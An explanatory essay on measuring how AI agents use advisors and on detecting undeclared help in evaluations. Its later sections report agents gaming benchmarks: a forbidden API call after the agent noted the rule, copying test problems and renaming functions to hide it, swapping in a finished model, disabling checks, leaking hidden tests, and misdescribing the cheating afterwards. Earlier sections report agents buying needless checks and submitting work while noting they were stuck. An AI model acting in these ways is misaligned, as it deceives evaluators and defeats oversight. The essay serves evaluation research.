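Flash scored 48.0 percent with ARIA and Pro, and the advice and its timing accounted for a 30-point gain over Flash alone. The score was 14 points lower than Pro's alone, but leaving the work to Flash saved $23.81. Credit for the score should not be divided into 18 points for Flash and 30 for its helpers, because Flash carried out every action in the tasks that make up the gain, and Pro, as an advisor, could not have solved any of them without an executor.

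A better executor might gain more from advice because it follows difficult advice more reliably, or gain less because it needs less help. According to Anthropic's documentation, the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's. The Zurich experiment could not test this because it used only one executor-advisor pair.

It's also unclear how much of the gain came from Pro being a better model, because Pro ran at high effort and Flash at low effort. Effort alone can change a score a great deal. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 11.5 percent on the 50 hardest tasks of the FrontierCode benchmark at low effort and 30.9 percent at maximum effort, while the cost per task rose from $5.35 to $19.00. On another test, Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.1 rose only from about 53 to 61 percent. We can't tell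 from these figures how much Flash would have gained, but running Flash alone at high effort would have shown how much of the 44-point gap required a different model.

Some of the benefit of the final check may likewise have come from the extra round of work it allowed. If Pro's review found the work off track, the harness let Flash revise it once more. ARIA consulted at this stage about 1.5 times per SWE-bench task on average, so many attempts must have gone through a review, a revision and a second review. An evaluator could test where the benefit came from by giving Flash the same extra round with no advice, and separately with advice from a second copy of Flash. If the copy's advice helped nearly as much as Pro's, the gain would come mostly from having the work reviewed rather than from Pro's greater ability.

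Measuring only how much a given advisor helps a given executor avoids some of these problems. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), researchers kept the executor fixed and trained a small model to advise it. They saved several versions of the advisor during training and chose between them by paired lift, the difference in the executor's results on the same held-out tasks with and without the advice. Choosing the version whose advice most closely matched its training examples might have produced a less helpful advisor, because advice can look right and still not help the executor that receives it.

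In this design the advisor doesn't need to be the stronger model. It learns to produce guidance in a fixed format, not to do the tasks itself, so its own score on them would mean little, and there would be no sensible gap between the two models' scores to recover. An evaluator can still measure the lift, meaning how much the advice raises the agent's score.

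## Whether asking well is the agent's own skill

How much an agent gains from an advisor depends partly on the agent, which may have to notice that it needs help, ask a useful question and judge the answer. Some people think an evaluation should reward these abilities because users rely on them. An engineer who checks an unclear instruction before spending a day on it is better at the job than one who guesses. Others reply that asking well is a different ability from solving the task, so a test of programming or chess should not award points for it.

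The evidence so far suggests that being good at solving problems and being good at asking often don't go together. If they always did, the dispute would hardly matter, because one score would rank agents correctly on both.

### Solving a task and noticing what is missing

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) takes programming and database tasks that leading models could mostly solve and puts three to five gaps in each, by removing necessary information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. An agent usually discovers the gaps only as it works. It can then question a simulated human, a language model that returns a stored answer if the question targets one of the gaps. The simulated human offers no advice, so the benchmark tests whether agents ask for missing facts, not how well they use an advisor.

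To score the questions, Trinh and colleagues combine precision, the share of questions that target a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent closes:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. An agent that closes four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80 percent but a precision of 8 percent, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5 percent. The table gives Ask-F1 and the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

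| Model | Database tasks, all information given | Database tasks, had to ask | Ask-F1 | Programming tasks, all information given | Programming tasks, had to ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 22.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 32.1 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 44.5 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 29.9 |

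The two GPT models solved exactly the same share of database tasks when they had all the information, but when they had to ask for missing information, GPT-5.4 solved three times as many as the other. An ordinary benchmark would have rated them equal. The GPT models seldom identified that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 did so more often but didn't always act on it. In 45 percent of one class of failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work.

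On the programming tasks, Opus 4.6 solved the most when it had to ask, but had the lowest Ask-F1 because only about a quarter of its questions were about missing information. Unnecessary questions don't stop an agent from solving a task, although they would annoy a real colleague. Newer versions have since replaced all four models, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

Models can also ask too often. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 written scenarios in which they worked with an unreliable partner and made three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on the partner, check its work or assist it. The scenarios specify every loss and probability, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice exactly. A check is worthwhile only if it lowers the expected later losses by more than the loss it adds. In one scenario, a check added a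 loss of 0.30 and lowered the expected later losses by 0.046, but six of the seven models chose to check.

In 32 scenarios where no check was worth its price, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 needless checks would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9 percent of the 324 scenarios.

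The two experiments used different models, but the setting probably explains much of the contrast. Chu and Huang told the models that the partner could fail and listed checking among the options. In HiL-Bench, agents had to discover for themselves that something was wrong. Weighing an offer of help is easier than realising mid-task that help is needed, and performance on the first is weak evidence of ability at the second.

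### Training the agent to ask

If training can build good asking into the model itself, there is a strong case that the skill is the agent's own. According to *Ask Your Advisor*, SWE-Protégé (Kon and colleagues, 2026) trains a small software-engineering agent to recognise when it needs an expert and to act on the guidance it receives. The Zurich team, by contrast, trained only its controller.

Trinh and colleagues tested whether such training teaches a general skill. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that hit a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks, it asked better questions and solved more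 of the 30 test tasks in the same field. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in programming, and one trained only on programming asked better questions in database tasks. This is good evidence that the model had learned something that carries over between kinds of task, though 30 tasks per field is a small test.

A system can get similar benefits without the small model learning to ask. The small language model (SLM) in *R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) never makes a request, despite the paper's subtitle, "Teaching SLMs When to Ask for Help". At each step it proposes several actions, a checking program scores them, and a small separate network estimates the risk that the small model will fail the task. If the risk is too high, a stronger model takes the step instead, so the system is a router.

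Averaged over four small models, the router raised success on a set of text-based household tasks from 64.6 to 98.2 percent, matching the stronger model's own score, with the stronger model taking 41.7 percent of the steps. On command-line tasks, success rose from 81.1 to 93.3 percent, and the stronger model handled 33.9 percent of the calls. The router usefully reduces use of the stronger model, but the skill of knowing when to consult it would not transfer if someone moved the small model to another harness. The model in the HiL-Bench experiment would keep that skill after such a move.

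An assisted score is not enough to tell these cases apart. To credit an agent with good timing, an evaluator has to know whether the agent itself decided when to ask, and ideally whether it still decides well in a harness it wasn't trained in.

### A small advisor for a larger model

Most of the advisors discussed so far were more capable than the agents they helped. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead trained small open models to advise large commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain. The advisor writes advice for a particular problem, and the large model answers with that advice in its context. The quality of the answer determines the advisor's reward, so over many rounds the advisor learns which advice improves the other model's results. To save money, the team trained each advisor with a cheap model answering the problems, then used the trained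 advisor with a more expensive one.

In one test, the executor had to work out a person's tax bill or refund from a profile and the full filing instructions. It made a first attempt, the advisor commented, and the executor revised its answer. The paper reports that GPT-5's accuracy rose from 31.2 percent alone to 53.6 percent with the advisor. The 71 percent improvement in the abstract is this 22.4-point gain as a share of the starting score.

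But GPT-5's score without advice was oddly low, and Asawa and colleagues have no clear explanation for it. Even with advice, GPT-5 did worse than the much cheaper GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 64.8 percent without an advisor. The current version of the paper replaces GPT-5 with GPT-5.2, which rose from 67.2 to 85.6 percent with advice. That is better evidence that a small advisor can help a capable executor, although the test set has only 25 tax cases.

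The score of GPT-4.1 mini, the executor, fell from 64.8 to 52.0 percent with an untrained advisor and rose to 76.8 percent with the trained one. It had the same chance to revise both times, so the difference came from the advice, and revising does not explain the gain by itself.

The small model could help because it had learned something specific that the large one lacked, not because it was better at reasoning in general. In another test, the executor had to write reviews at each reader's preferred length, which it had not been told. The advisor learned these lengths from its rewards. Training an advisor did not significantly improve results on ordinary mathematics problems, where the advisor had nothing new to contribute. The gain also shrank when the executor already knew more. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, the trained advisor raised GPT-4o mini's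 text-similarity score from 33.1 to 45.8, but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8.

Performance gap recovered can even be negative for such a pair. If the small model could solve 20 percent of the tax cases alone, GPT-5 would have recovered (53.6 − 31.2) / (20 − 31.2), or minus 200 percent, of the gap, even though the advice helped. The usual complaint about assisted scores, that a weak agent borrows a strong one's ability, does not apply here, but the complaint about preparation does, because the team trained the tax advisor on 75 cases from the same benchmark as the test.

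None of these gains reflect skill in asking, because the harness delivered the advice on a schedule. Asawa and colleagues also tried letting the executor call the advisor as a tool. They expected this to be the most efficient arrangement, but leading models rarely called the advisor. *Ask Your Advisor* similarly found that the agent's own requests were few and late. The tax result does show that the executor could use good advice it had not requested.

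### Being told a chess engine's answer

How a model receives help also affects how it learns to use that help. Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, trained Qwen3 models to work with Lc0, a strong chess engine built on a neural network. Although Lc0 is not a language model, the Qwen models still had to decide when to call it and what to do with the result.

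The study compared two versions of the system. In LLAMIA-Verb, a call to the engine, Lc0, returned text listing its preferred moves with probabilities and evaluations. In LLAMIA, the call returned the same text and part of the engine's internal state. Lc0 represents a position as a long list of numbers, which carries far more information than the few moves it would recommend. A small network converted these numbers into 32 units in the format the language model uses for words, so the model could read them alongside the text. Both versions had the same instructions, tools and rewards.

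LLAMIA did better than LLAMIA-Verb on all six of the study's tasks. The difference was largest when the models predicted which chess puzzles people would find interesting. LLAMIA's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.52 with users' votes, compared with 0.08 for LLAMIA-Verb (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). A list of good moves contains little information about whether a puzzle is elegant or surprising. On commentary for whole games, which GPT-4o graded from 0 to 1, LLAMIA scored 0.75 and LLAMIA-Verb 0.40. When the team replaced some of the 32 units with units from other positions, performance fell towards that of LLAMIA-Verb, so the gain came from what the units contained.

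GPT-4o also sorted 500 attempts per task for each system into five patterns of use:

- **Following:** the model adopts the engine's top recommendation.
- **Overriding:** it consults the engine, then chooses something else.
- **Testing an alternative:** it plays a hypothetical move, calls the engine again and compares the two positions.
- **Looking several moves ahead:** it links two or three such tests together.
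- **Abstaining:** it acts on its own knowledge and does not call the engine.

LLAMIA's most common pattern changed with the task. When playing to win, it followed the engine in 65 percent of attempts. When predicting what a human of a given strength would play, it most often overrode the engine (48 percent), and for commentary it most often tested alternatives (40 percent). LLAMIA-Verb mainly followed the engine on every task, in 62 to 76 percent of attempts. It also made more calls per problem, 2.9 compared with LLAMIA's 1.9.

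Copying the engine makes sense for a player who wants the best move, but it is a mistake for someone predicting what a beginner will do. Whether a high rate of following advice is good therefore depends on the goal. The comparison also complicates the claim that asking well is the agent's own skill, because the same language model with the same rewards developed different habits when the engine's output came in a different form. Consultation skill seems to depend on the pairing of agent and helper, much as the benefit of a harness depends on the model.

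The study also supports keeping a separate score for solving. The team excluded GPT-5.1 with Lc0 access from a puzzle-solving test because it could have scored almost perfectly by relaying the engine's moves.

### Measures of consultation skill

These experiments suggest four measures that an evaluator can report beside the unassisted score. One is whether the agent asks for help when it needs it. This is straightforward to measure in HiL-Bench because the designers know where the gaps are. With an advisor, nobody knows in advance which moments matter, so an evaluator has to estimate this. One way is to save the state of the task at a given moment and continue from there many times, half with advice and half without. Advice was needed at that moment if it raised the chance of success by enough to justify the call.

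The evaluator has to test moments when the agent didn't ask for advice as well as moments when it did. If advice was worthwhile at 6 of the 10 moments when the agent asked, its precision is 60 percent. If advice would have been worthwhile at 12 moments in all, the agent caught 6 of them, so its recall is 50 percent. If the evaluator tested only the moments when the agent asked, an agent that asked once, at an obvious crisis, would look perfect. Testing both kinds of moment takes a lot of work, and an easier check is to compare the agent's timing with the same number of calls made at random.

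An evaluator should also measure both whether the agent follows good advice and whether it rejects bad advice, because an agent that follows all advice will do perfectly on the first measure and terribly on the second. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested both with six recent models. The agents had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. The advisor, GPT-5, had the right answer and secret instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it.

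Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71 percent of the time. Good advice raised the success rate by 19.9 percentage points and bad advice lowered it by 40.6. In net terms, good advice fixed roughly 70 percent of the cases the agents would have failed, and bad advice made them fail about 57 percent of those they would have got right. At these rates, an advisor would have to be helpful about two-thirds of the time for the agents to break even. Deliberate deception is probably harder to resist than an honest mistake, so the break-even rate may be lower for an ordinary advisor.

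Success without advice correlated only weakly with success under bad advice (0.28 across the 18 combinations of model and task). This is consistent with resisting bad advice being a separate ability, but the three sets contained only 4, 10 and 10 tasks, too few to rule out a moderate link. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points to bad advice on the websites and 10 on the code, so a single figure for its resistance would hide this difference.

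The agents often followed bad advice that they were able to recognise. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the advised action from −1 to 1 before acting, every model's average rating was positive for good advice and negative for bad. The team then built a harness that used such ratings to decide whether the agent should follow the advice. This brought performance under bad advice back towards the unassisted level and kept most of the benefit of good advice. As with timing, an evaluator would have to say whether the judgement came from the agent or from the software around it. Agents also ignore good advice. In *Ask Your Advisor*, they did so 36 to 40 percent of the time at the final check on programming tasks and under 7 percent of the time in customer service.

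The remaining measure is how well the agent works without the advisor. Removing the advisor returns the Berkeley executors to their original scores, because training changed only the advisor. With an agent like SWE-Protégé, training changes the executor itself. The executor might learn from the expert's guidance and become a better programmer, as the Qwen model in *Continual-ARC* became better at puzzles, or it might learn to hand over every difficulty and become worse at working alone. The assisted score could rise in either case, so an evaluator needs the agent's unassisted scores from before and after training.

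## Whether undeclared help can be detected and controlled

An unassisted score is useful only if the evaluator can be confident that no other model helped. Evaluators can control most of what an agent does on their own machines, but they have only indirect evidence of what happens on the provider's machines.

### A forbidden call in PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) documents an agent that called another model after noting that the rules forbade it. The benchmark tests whether agents can do post-training, the stage of AI development that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The agent receives one of four small raw models, one of seven target tests, a powerful graphics processor and ten hours. It can search the web freely and choose its own data and methods. It then submits the trained model, whose result on the target test is the agent's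 score.

The rules forbid agents to train on the test questions, alter the scoring script, or train or submit any model that did not start from the one they received. The tests of creative writing and health advice use OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as a grader, so agents had access to a working OpenAI API key. Rank and colleagues added an instruction to use the API only for scoring, and report that this made misuse much rarer but did not end it.

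The agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, was training a Qwen model for creative writing. Early in the run, it wrote that generating training data through OpenAI's interface was disallowed, and it turned to public datasets instead. Training then failed for hours, with the small model producing garbled text. With about three hours left, the agent considered using OpenAI's interface to generate 200 to 500 example prompts and responses. It ran a script that called GPT-4o mini, without mentioning the rule again. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then.

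This was undeclared help, because GPT-4o mini did part of the agent's work against the rules. GPT-4o mini is much weaker than the agent, though, so the agent wasn't borrowing a stronger model's ability. The agent probably used it to get a lot of examples quickly. In another run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote training examples itself, which the rules allowed. The rules also didn't prohibit an agent from downloading an open model and having it write examples on the local processor, so excluding all help from other models would have required a broader rule.

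### What the PostTrainBench judge looked for

Rank and colleagues used a second agent, GPT-5.1 Codex running in Codex CLI, to judge whether each run had broken the rules. The judge inspected the code that the run left behind and decided whether the agent had trained on test data and whether it had trained or submitted a disallowed model. Its instructions didn't cover calls to other models, and they listed running a downloaded model as allowed. The judge's results therefore can't show how often agents got the kind of help that GPT-4o mini gave, so the one published case is best treated as a minimum.

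When Rank and colleagues extended the evaluation to more agents, they found 23 cases of suspected contamination across five agents, all involving test data. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times so that the small model would memorise them. Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria for the health test and wrote training data to match. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its scripts and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to see. It also used a public dataset that contained problems derived from a programming test. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of the 23 cases, in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

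The audit also found one swapped model. After its own training failed repeatedly, Kimi K2.5 submitted the finished version of the small model that Qwen's developers released. It wrote in a script comment, "we'll use the instruct model as our final submission". The swap was a forbidden use of another model, but it wasn't a consultation, since the other model gave no advice and did no work during the task.

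The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports a best agent average of 27.9 percent, up from 23.2 in March, and still lists unauthorised use of API keys among the failures. Evaluators can't assume that agents will follow the rules more closely as they get better at the task. In the March results, the agent with the highest average also had the most flags.

### Rules, keys and network access

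A written rule is the easiest safeguard to put in place. It prevents violations caused by misunderstanding and gives reviewers a definite standard to check against. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that some of its own rules had been too vague or too broad. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the example of CVE-Bench, a test in which agents attack software through a known vulnerability. The old rule forbade looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for agents to download and study the software. The new rule allows this but forbids looking up detailed analyses of the vulnerability or ready-made attack code.

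A rule about help needs the same precision. It has to cover other companies' models, other instances of the agent's own model, and models the agent downloads, because an agent could reasonably read "no outside help" as allowing some of these. Even a precise rule fails if the agent ignores it, or if the rule drops out of the agent's context, as may have happened in PostTrainBench.

Removing usable keys works whether or not the agent remembers the rule. Rank and colleagues could have kept the OpenAI key on a separate machine that graded the small model's answers and returned only a score. The call to GPT-4o mini would then have failed. But this only stops the agent from using the evaluator's own keys. An agent might still find a key left in public code, use a free chat service that needs no key, or run an open model locally.

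Network restrictions stop the first two of these. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline. In its cybersecurity tests, agents can install software packages and visit a list of approved sites. A network block also makes a stolen key useless, as long as no approved site passes requests on to a model. It doesn't stop an agent from running a model that is already on the machine, or one it can download from an approved site.

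Blocking the network has a drawback, because some tasks need it. PostTrainBench agents have to find training data, and most real programmers can look things up. CAISI notes that full access may be the most realistic condition for measuring the most a model can do. An evaluator who wants an unassisted score, though, should ask whether agents need the internet for anything except reaching other models or answers. In CAISI's tests, agents most commonly used it to install software, which an evaluator can often do beforehand.

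Isolation can also fail. In one 2026 evaluation, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated. Designers often overestimate how secure their tests are. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that looks for ways to get a high score on a benchmark without doing the tasks. It got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. The attacks used weaknesses in scoring and leaked answers, not help from a second model, but the paper lists unrestricted internet access among the flaws. It recommends checking for such flaws before release and provides a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. On four benchmarks, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of tasks open to such attacks from nearly all to under 10 percent.

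### A logged gateway and limits on calls

Some tests have to allow model calls, either because a model does the grading or because the evaluator wants an assisted score. The evaluator can send these calls through one gateway, a server that holds the API keys, allows calls only to approved models, and records each request and reply. In PostTrainBench, a gateway could have accepted requests to grade the small model's answers and refused the request for training examples.

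A gateway records only the calls that pass through it, so it has to be combined with a network block. If the agent can write freely to the grading model, it can also get undeclared help through the gateway by putting a question in the text it submits for grading. The evaluator can reduce this risk by having the gateway write the grading request and return only a number.

Providers sometimes supply part of this record. In the mode documented in OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a model can start sub-agents on OpenAI's servers, and the actions that coordinate them may appear in the response as separate items. When these items appear, an evaluator can at least see that sub-agents took part, but only by saving the full response rather than just the final answer.

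Limits on calls and tokens cap permitted help at a known amount, but the evaluator has to check what each setting limits. OpenAI's mode allows up to three sub-agents at a time by default, with no fixed limit on the total, so a long run could use dozens without exceeding the setting.

Help can matter even under a low limit on requests. In the Zurich experiment, an average of fewer than one request per programming task was enough to raise the agent's score noticeably. Someone checking the log could easily dismiss so few calls as harmless.

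### Reading the transcripts

Transcript review can find violations that the other safeguards failed to prevent. CAISI built a tool that uses language models to search transcripts of past tests for cheating, and Hamin and Edelman published the results in December 2025. They count a run as cheating if the model exploited a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test works. Their figures are lower bounds for the share of runs that succeeded by cheating.

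| Test | How agents cheated | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Finding answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looking up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Disabling checks so that the tests pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's private version | Crashing the server by other means than the set vulnerability | 4.8% |

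These cases show that automated review can find rare violations in a large archive, though none of them involved a second model. A call to another model might be easier to find than some of those violations, because it usually leaves a web address or a model's name in the agent's commands. It could be harder if it is buried in a long script, or if the agent runs a program that calls a model without any visible sign.

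CAISI improved its tool by starting with reviewers that flagged too much, then having people check the flags and refine the criteria. In one case it started by flagging every internet search, and an evaluator looking for undeclared help could similarly start by flagging every outside request. CAISI also gives the reviewers the intended solution and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, and it combines the judgements of several models. Before they had the solution, the reviewers often flagged legitimate work as cheating, especially in hacking challenges, where designers hide the answers in many places.

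People confirmed each successful case that CAISI reported. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch violations that the models missed. Finding those requires people to read unflagged transcripts, which is slow when violations are rare. If 0.3 percent of unflagged runs contained a violation, a random sample of 100 would include at least one only about 26 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of including one would require a sample of about 1,000.

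Unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. For example, agents tried to guess answers or edited test files that the scoring system then restored. Evaluators looking for undeclared help should count failed attempts too. A blocked call to another model does not change the score, but it shows that the agent was willing to break the rule and that the result depended on the block.

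Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for reading its transcript. Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its capability evaluations, according to its report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* says that the institute tested five models in security tasks and that, when asked about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026) adds that models often did not reason about the cheating in their written thoughts. A reviewer therefore has to examine the commands an agent ran as well as its explanations. The PostTrainBench agent was unusually easy to catch because it wrote down both the rule and its later plan.

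Wang, Li and colleagues object that reviewing an agent's run afterward finds a flaw only once the agent has exploited it, and they cite several studies in which such detectors proved unreliable. Their objection supports closing known routes first, but the review is still useful because designers can't anticipate every route.

### Rerunning with access removed

An evaluator who still doubts a result can run the same tasks again without the suspected source of help. This measures how much the access mattered, even if the transcripts are unclear. If the score stays the same, that is good evidence that the source contributed little, whether or not the agent used it.

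A lower score without internet access is harder to interpret, because the agent loses software packages, documentation and published answers as well as other models. The evaluator can narrow down the cause by supplying the packages in advance, or by comparing runs that block only the addresses of known model providers with runs that block the whole network.

Chance also affects reruns, as Liu and Han's repeated runs showed. If an evaluator removes an agent's access to other models and reruns only the tasks it passed, some will fail by chance, and the score will appear to depend on that access even if it doesn't. A fair comparison requires rerunning all the tasks several times with access and several times without.

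None of this covers what happens on the provider's servers. If a provider routes some requests to a second model, the rerun will contain the same hidden help as the original run.

### Several models behind one interface

Some companies openly sell a group of models under one name. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* describes a product that selects and coordinates models from several developers and delivers the result through a single interface. The company's results table lists Fugu Ultra beside individual models. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, Fugu Ultra scores 73.7 percent, compared with 69.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.6 percent for GPT-5.5. A reader who didn't know what Fugu was could mistake this for a comparison of three individual models.

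Customers can't find out which models worked on a request, because Sakana AI treats this as proprietary. They can exclude particular models from the standard version of Fugu, but not from Fugu Ultra, which uses a fixed group. They can't learn much from the price either. When several models work on a request to the standard version, Sakana charges a single rate based on the most expensive model involved, and Fugu Ultra has fixed rates. The number of tokens, which Sakana reports for every request, may still give a clue.

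xAI reveals more about its own multi-agent product. According to xAI's *Multi Agent*, a request to the model grok-4.20-multi-agent starts either 4 or 16 agents, which discuss the problem before a leader writes the answer. The customer pays for the tokens of all of them but sees only the leader's answer and tool calls. The other agents' work is encrypted, and xAI includes it in the response only on request. A transcript reviewer could count the tokens but couldn't read the advice.

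In several of the interfaces that xAI supports for this product, the reasoning effort setting determines the number of agents, with 4 at low or medium effort and 16 at high or extra-high. An evaluator who ran every model at "high" to treat them equally would be comparing single models with a team of 16.

Both companies say their products contain several agents, so a careful evaluator can label the scores correctly. This is difficult when a provider doesn't disclose this information, because the client then has only the text as evidence.

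### Statistical tests of which model answered

Researchers have developed tests that try to identify a model from its output. Most of this work concerns resellers, companies that sell access to other developers' models, often at a discount. A reseller can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 11 of 24 such services failed identity checks. One service that advertised GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model.

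In Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, the test, called IRIS, asks for random numbers. Language models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits. IRIS compares the answers with samples from the genuine model and from likely substitutes, and it can also estimate what share of requests went to the substitute:

share = (*f* − *a*) / (*q* − *a*)

Here *f* is the share of answers from the service under test that look suspicious, *a* is the same share for the genuine model, and *q* is the same share for the substitute. Suppose 5 percent of the genuine model's answers look suspicious and 65 percent of the substitute's do. If 23 percent of the service's answers look suspicious, then (23 − 5) / (65 − 5), or 30 percent, of the requests probably went to the substitute.

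When a substitute model answered 30 percent of requests, IRIS detected it 85 percent of the time on average. It wrongly flagged a service that used no substitute 1.7 percent of the time. These figures cover pairs of models whose answers differ enough for the test to work. In a live check of providers that offered the same model, IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute these differences to the numerical precision and software the providers used to run the model. A flag can therefore reflect a real difference in output even when no second model was involved.

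*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a service with ordinary requests instead of special questions. The test runs its own copy of the advertised model and scores how unlikely each answer is under that copy. An honest provider's settings tend to raise or lower all the scores somewhat, so the test first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still score more than about three standard deviations above the expected value. A few will occur by chance, so the test flags the service only if the count in 200 answers exceeds a limit of between five and eight, depending on the model and type of request.

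A run of 200 requests cost under 16 cents in API charges. When a substitute answered only 10 percent of those requests, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On 26 honest services with ordinary settings, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9 percent. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, with long answers from the developer's own platform, the test detected that release at most 7 percent of the time, even when it answered a quarter of 400 requests. The test also flagged, in 79 to 99 percent of audits, an honest service that added its own instructions to every request. Because the test needs a copy of the model, it can't check closed models such as Claude or GPT.

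AgentProv largely avoids the problem with added instructions by looking at which tools a model picks. It offers several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records the model's choice many times. Models have stable preferences, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues used the test to tell apart all 630 pairs of 36 open models and all 36 pairs of nine closed OpenAI models. When they added a provider's instructions to an honest model, AgentProv raised a false alarm 7 percent of the time, compared with 67 and 53 percent for two text-based tests.

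These tests become less reliable in long conversations, which are normal for agents. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) shows that a model that takes over a conversation partway through picks up the style of the previous model. A text classifier detected Claude Haiku standing in for Claude Sonnet 87 percent of the time when Haiku had written the whole conversation, but only 54 percent when Haiku took over from Sonnet after four turns. When DeepSeek stood in for Sonnet, detection fell from 97 to 72 percent. The effect was much smaller when GPT-6.1 Sol was the advertised model.

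Long conversations also change a genuine model's answers. When Tian asked for random numbers in the style of IRIS and compared the answers with those from fresh conversations, the test wrongly flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28 percent of long sessions and the open model Gemma in all of them. Gemma's most common "random" digit changed from 3 to 7. A dishonest reseller could also recognise such questions and send them to the genuine model. A simple classifier identified 98 percent of test questions of several common kinds and misclassified only 1 percent of real requests as test questions.

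In Tian's own test, LINEUP, the auditor sends the conversation history at each tested turn to the official service four times, then ranks the suspect reply and the four official replies from most to least typical of the advertised model. If the suspect reply also comes from that model, it is equally likely to land in any of the five places, so the chance of ranking last in four consecutive turns is 1 in 625. With four turns, LINEUP detected 81 percent of substitutions and raised false alarms in 5.6 percent of sessions without substitution. The 16 extra calls cost about 45 cents for Sonnet.

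All four tests are designed to detect a different model writing the replies. They may miss an advisor whose guidance never reaches the client, because the executor still writes the text and chooses the tools. AgentProv would probably pass such a service, since the executor's preferences among equivalent tools needn't change. Advice in the context might shift the executor's style, as an earlier model's turns do, but Tian tested whole conversations, not short pieces of advice.

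The tests also need a reference that the auditor trusts, which for a closed model is normally the developer's official service. An auditor can use that service to check a reseller, but not to check the developer independently. If the official service always used a hidden second model, the reference samples would include that model's contribution too, so the tests would not detect it. Evaluators of closed models therefore depend largely on the developer's cooperation. METR, for instance, had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and to OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire, neither of which an ordinary customer gets.

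### How to score a run that broke the rules

Once an evaluator finds a violation, the result can depend heavily on what happens to that run. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR published three estimates:

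| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Accept them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts by the same model. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Its published examples involved no second model. In one, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

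Evaluators must also choose how to score runs in which the agent used undeclared help. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 alone and 20 with forbidden help, and fails the other 20. Its score is 60 percent if the evaluator counts the helped runs as failures, 75 percent if the evaluator discards them, and 80 percent if the evaluator counts them as successes. The 80 percent is an assisted score and shouldn't be reported as the agent's score alone. The 60 percent may be too low, since the agent might have solved some of the helped tasks alone.

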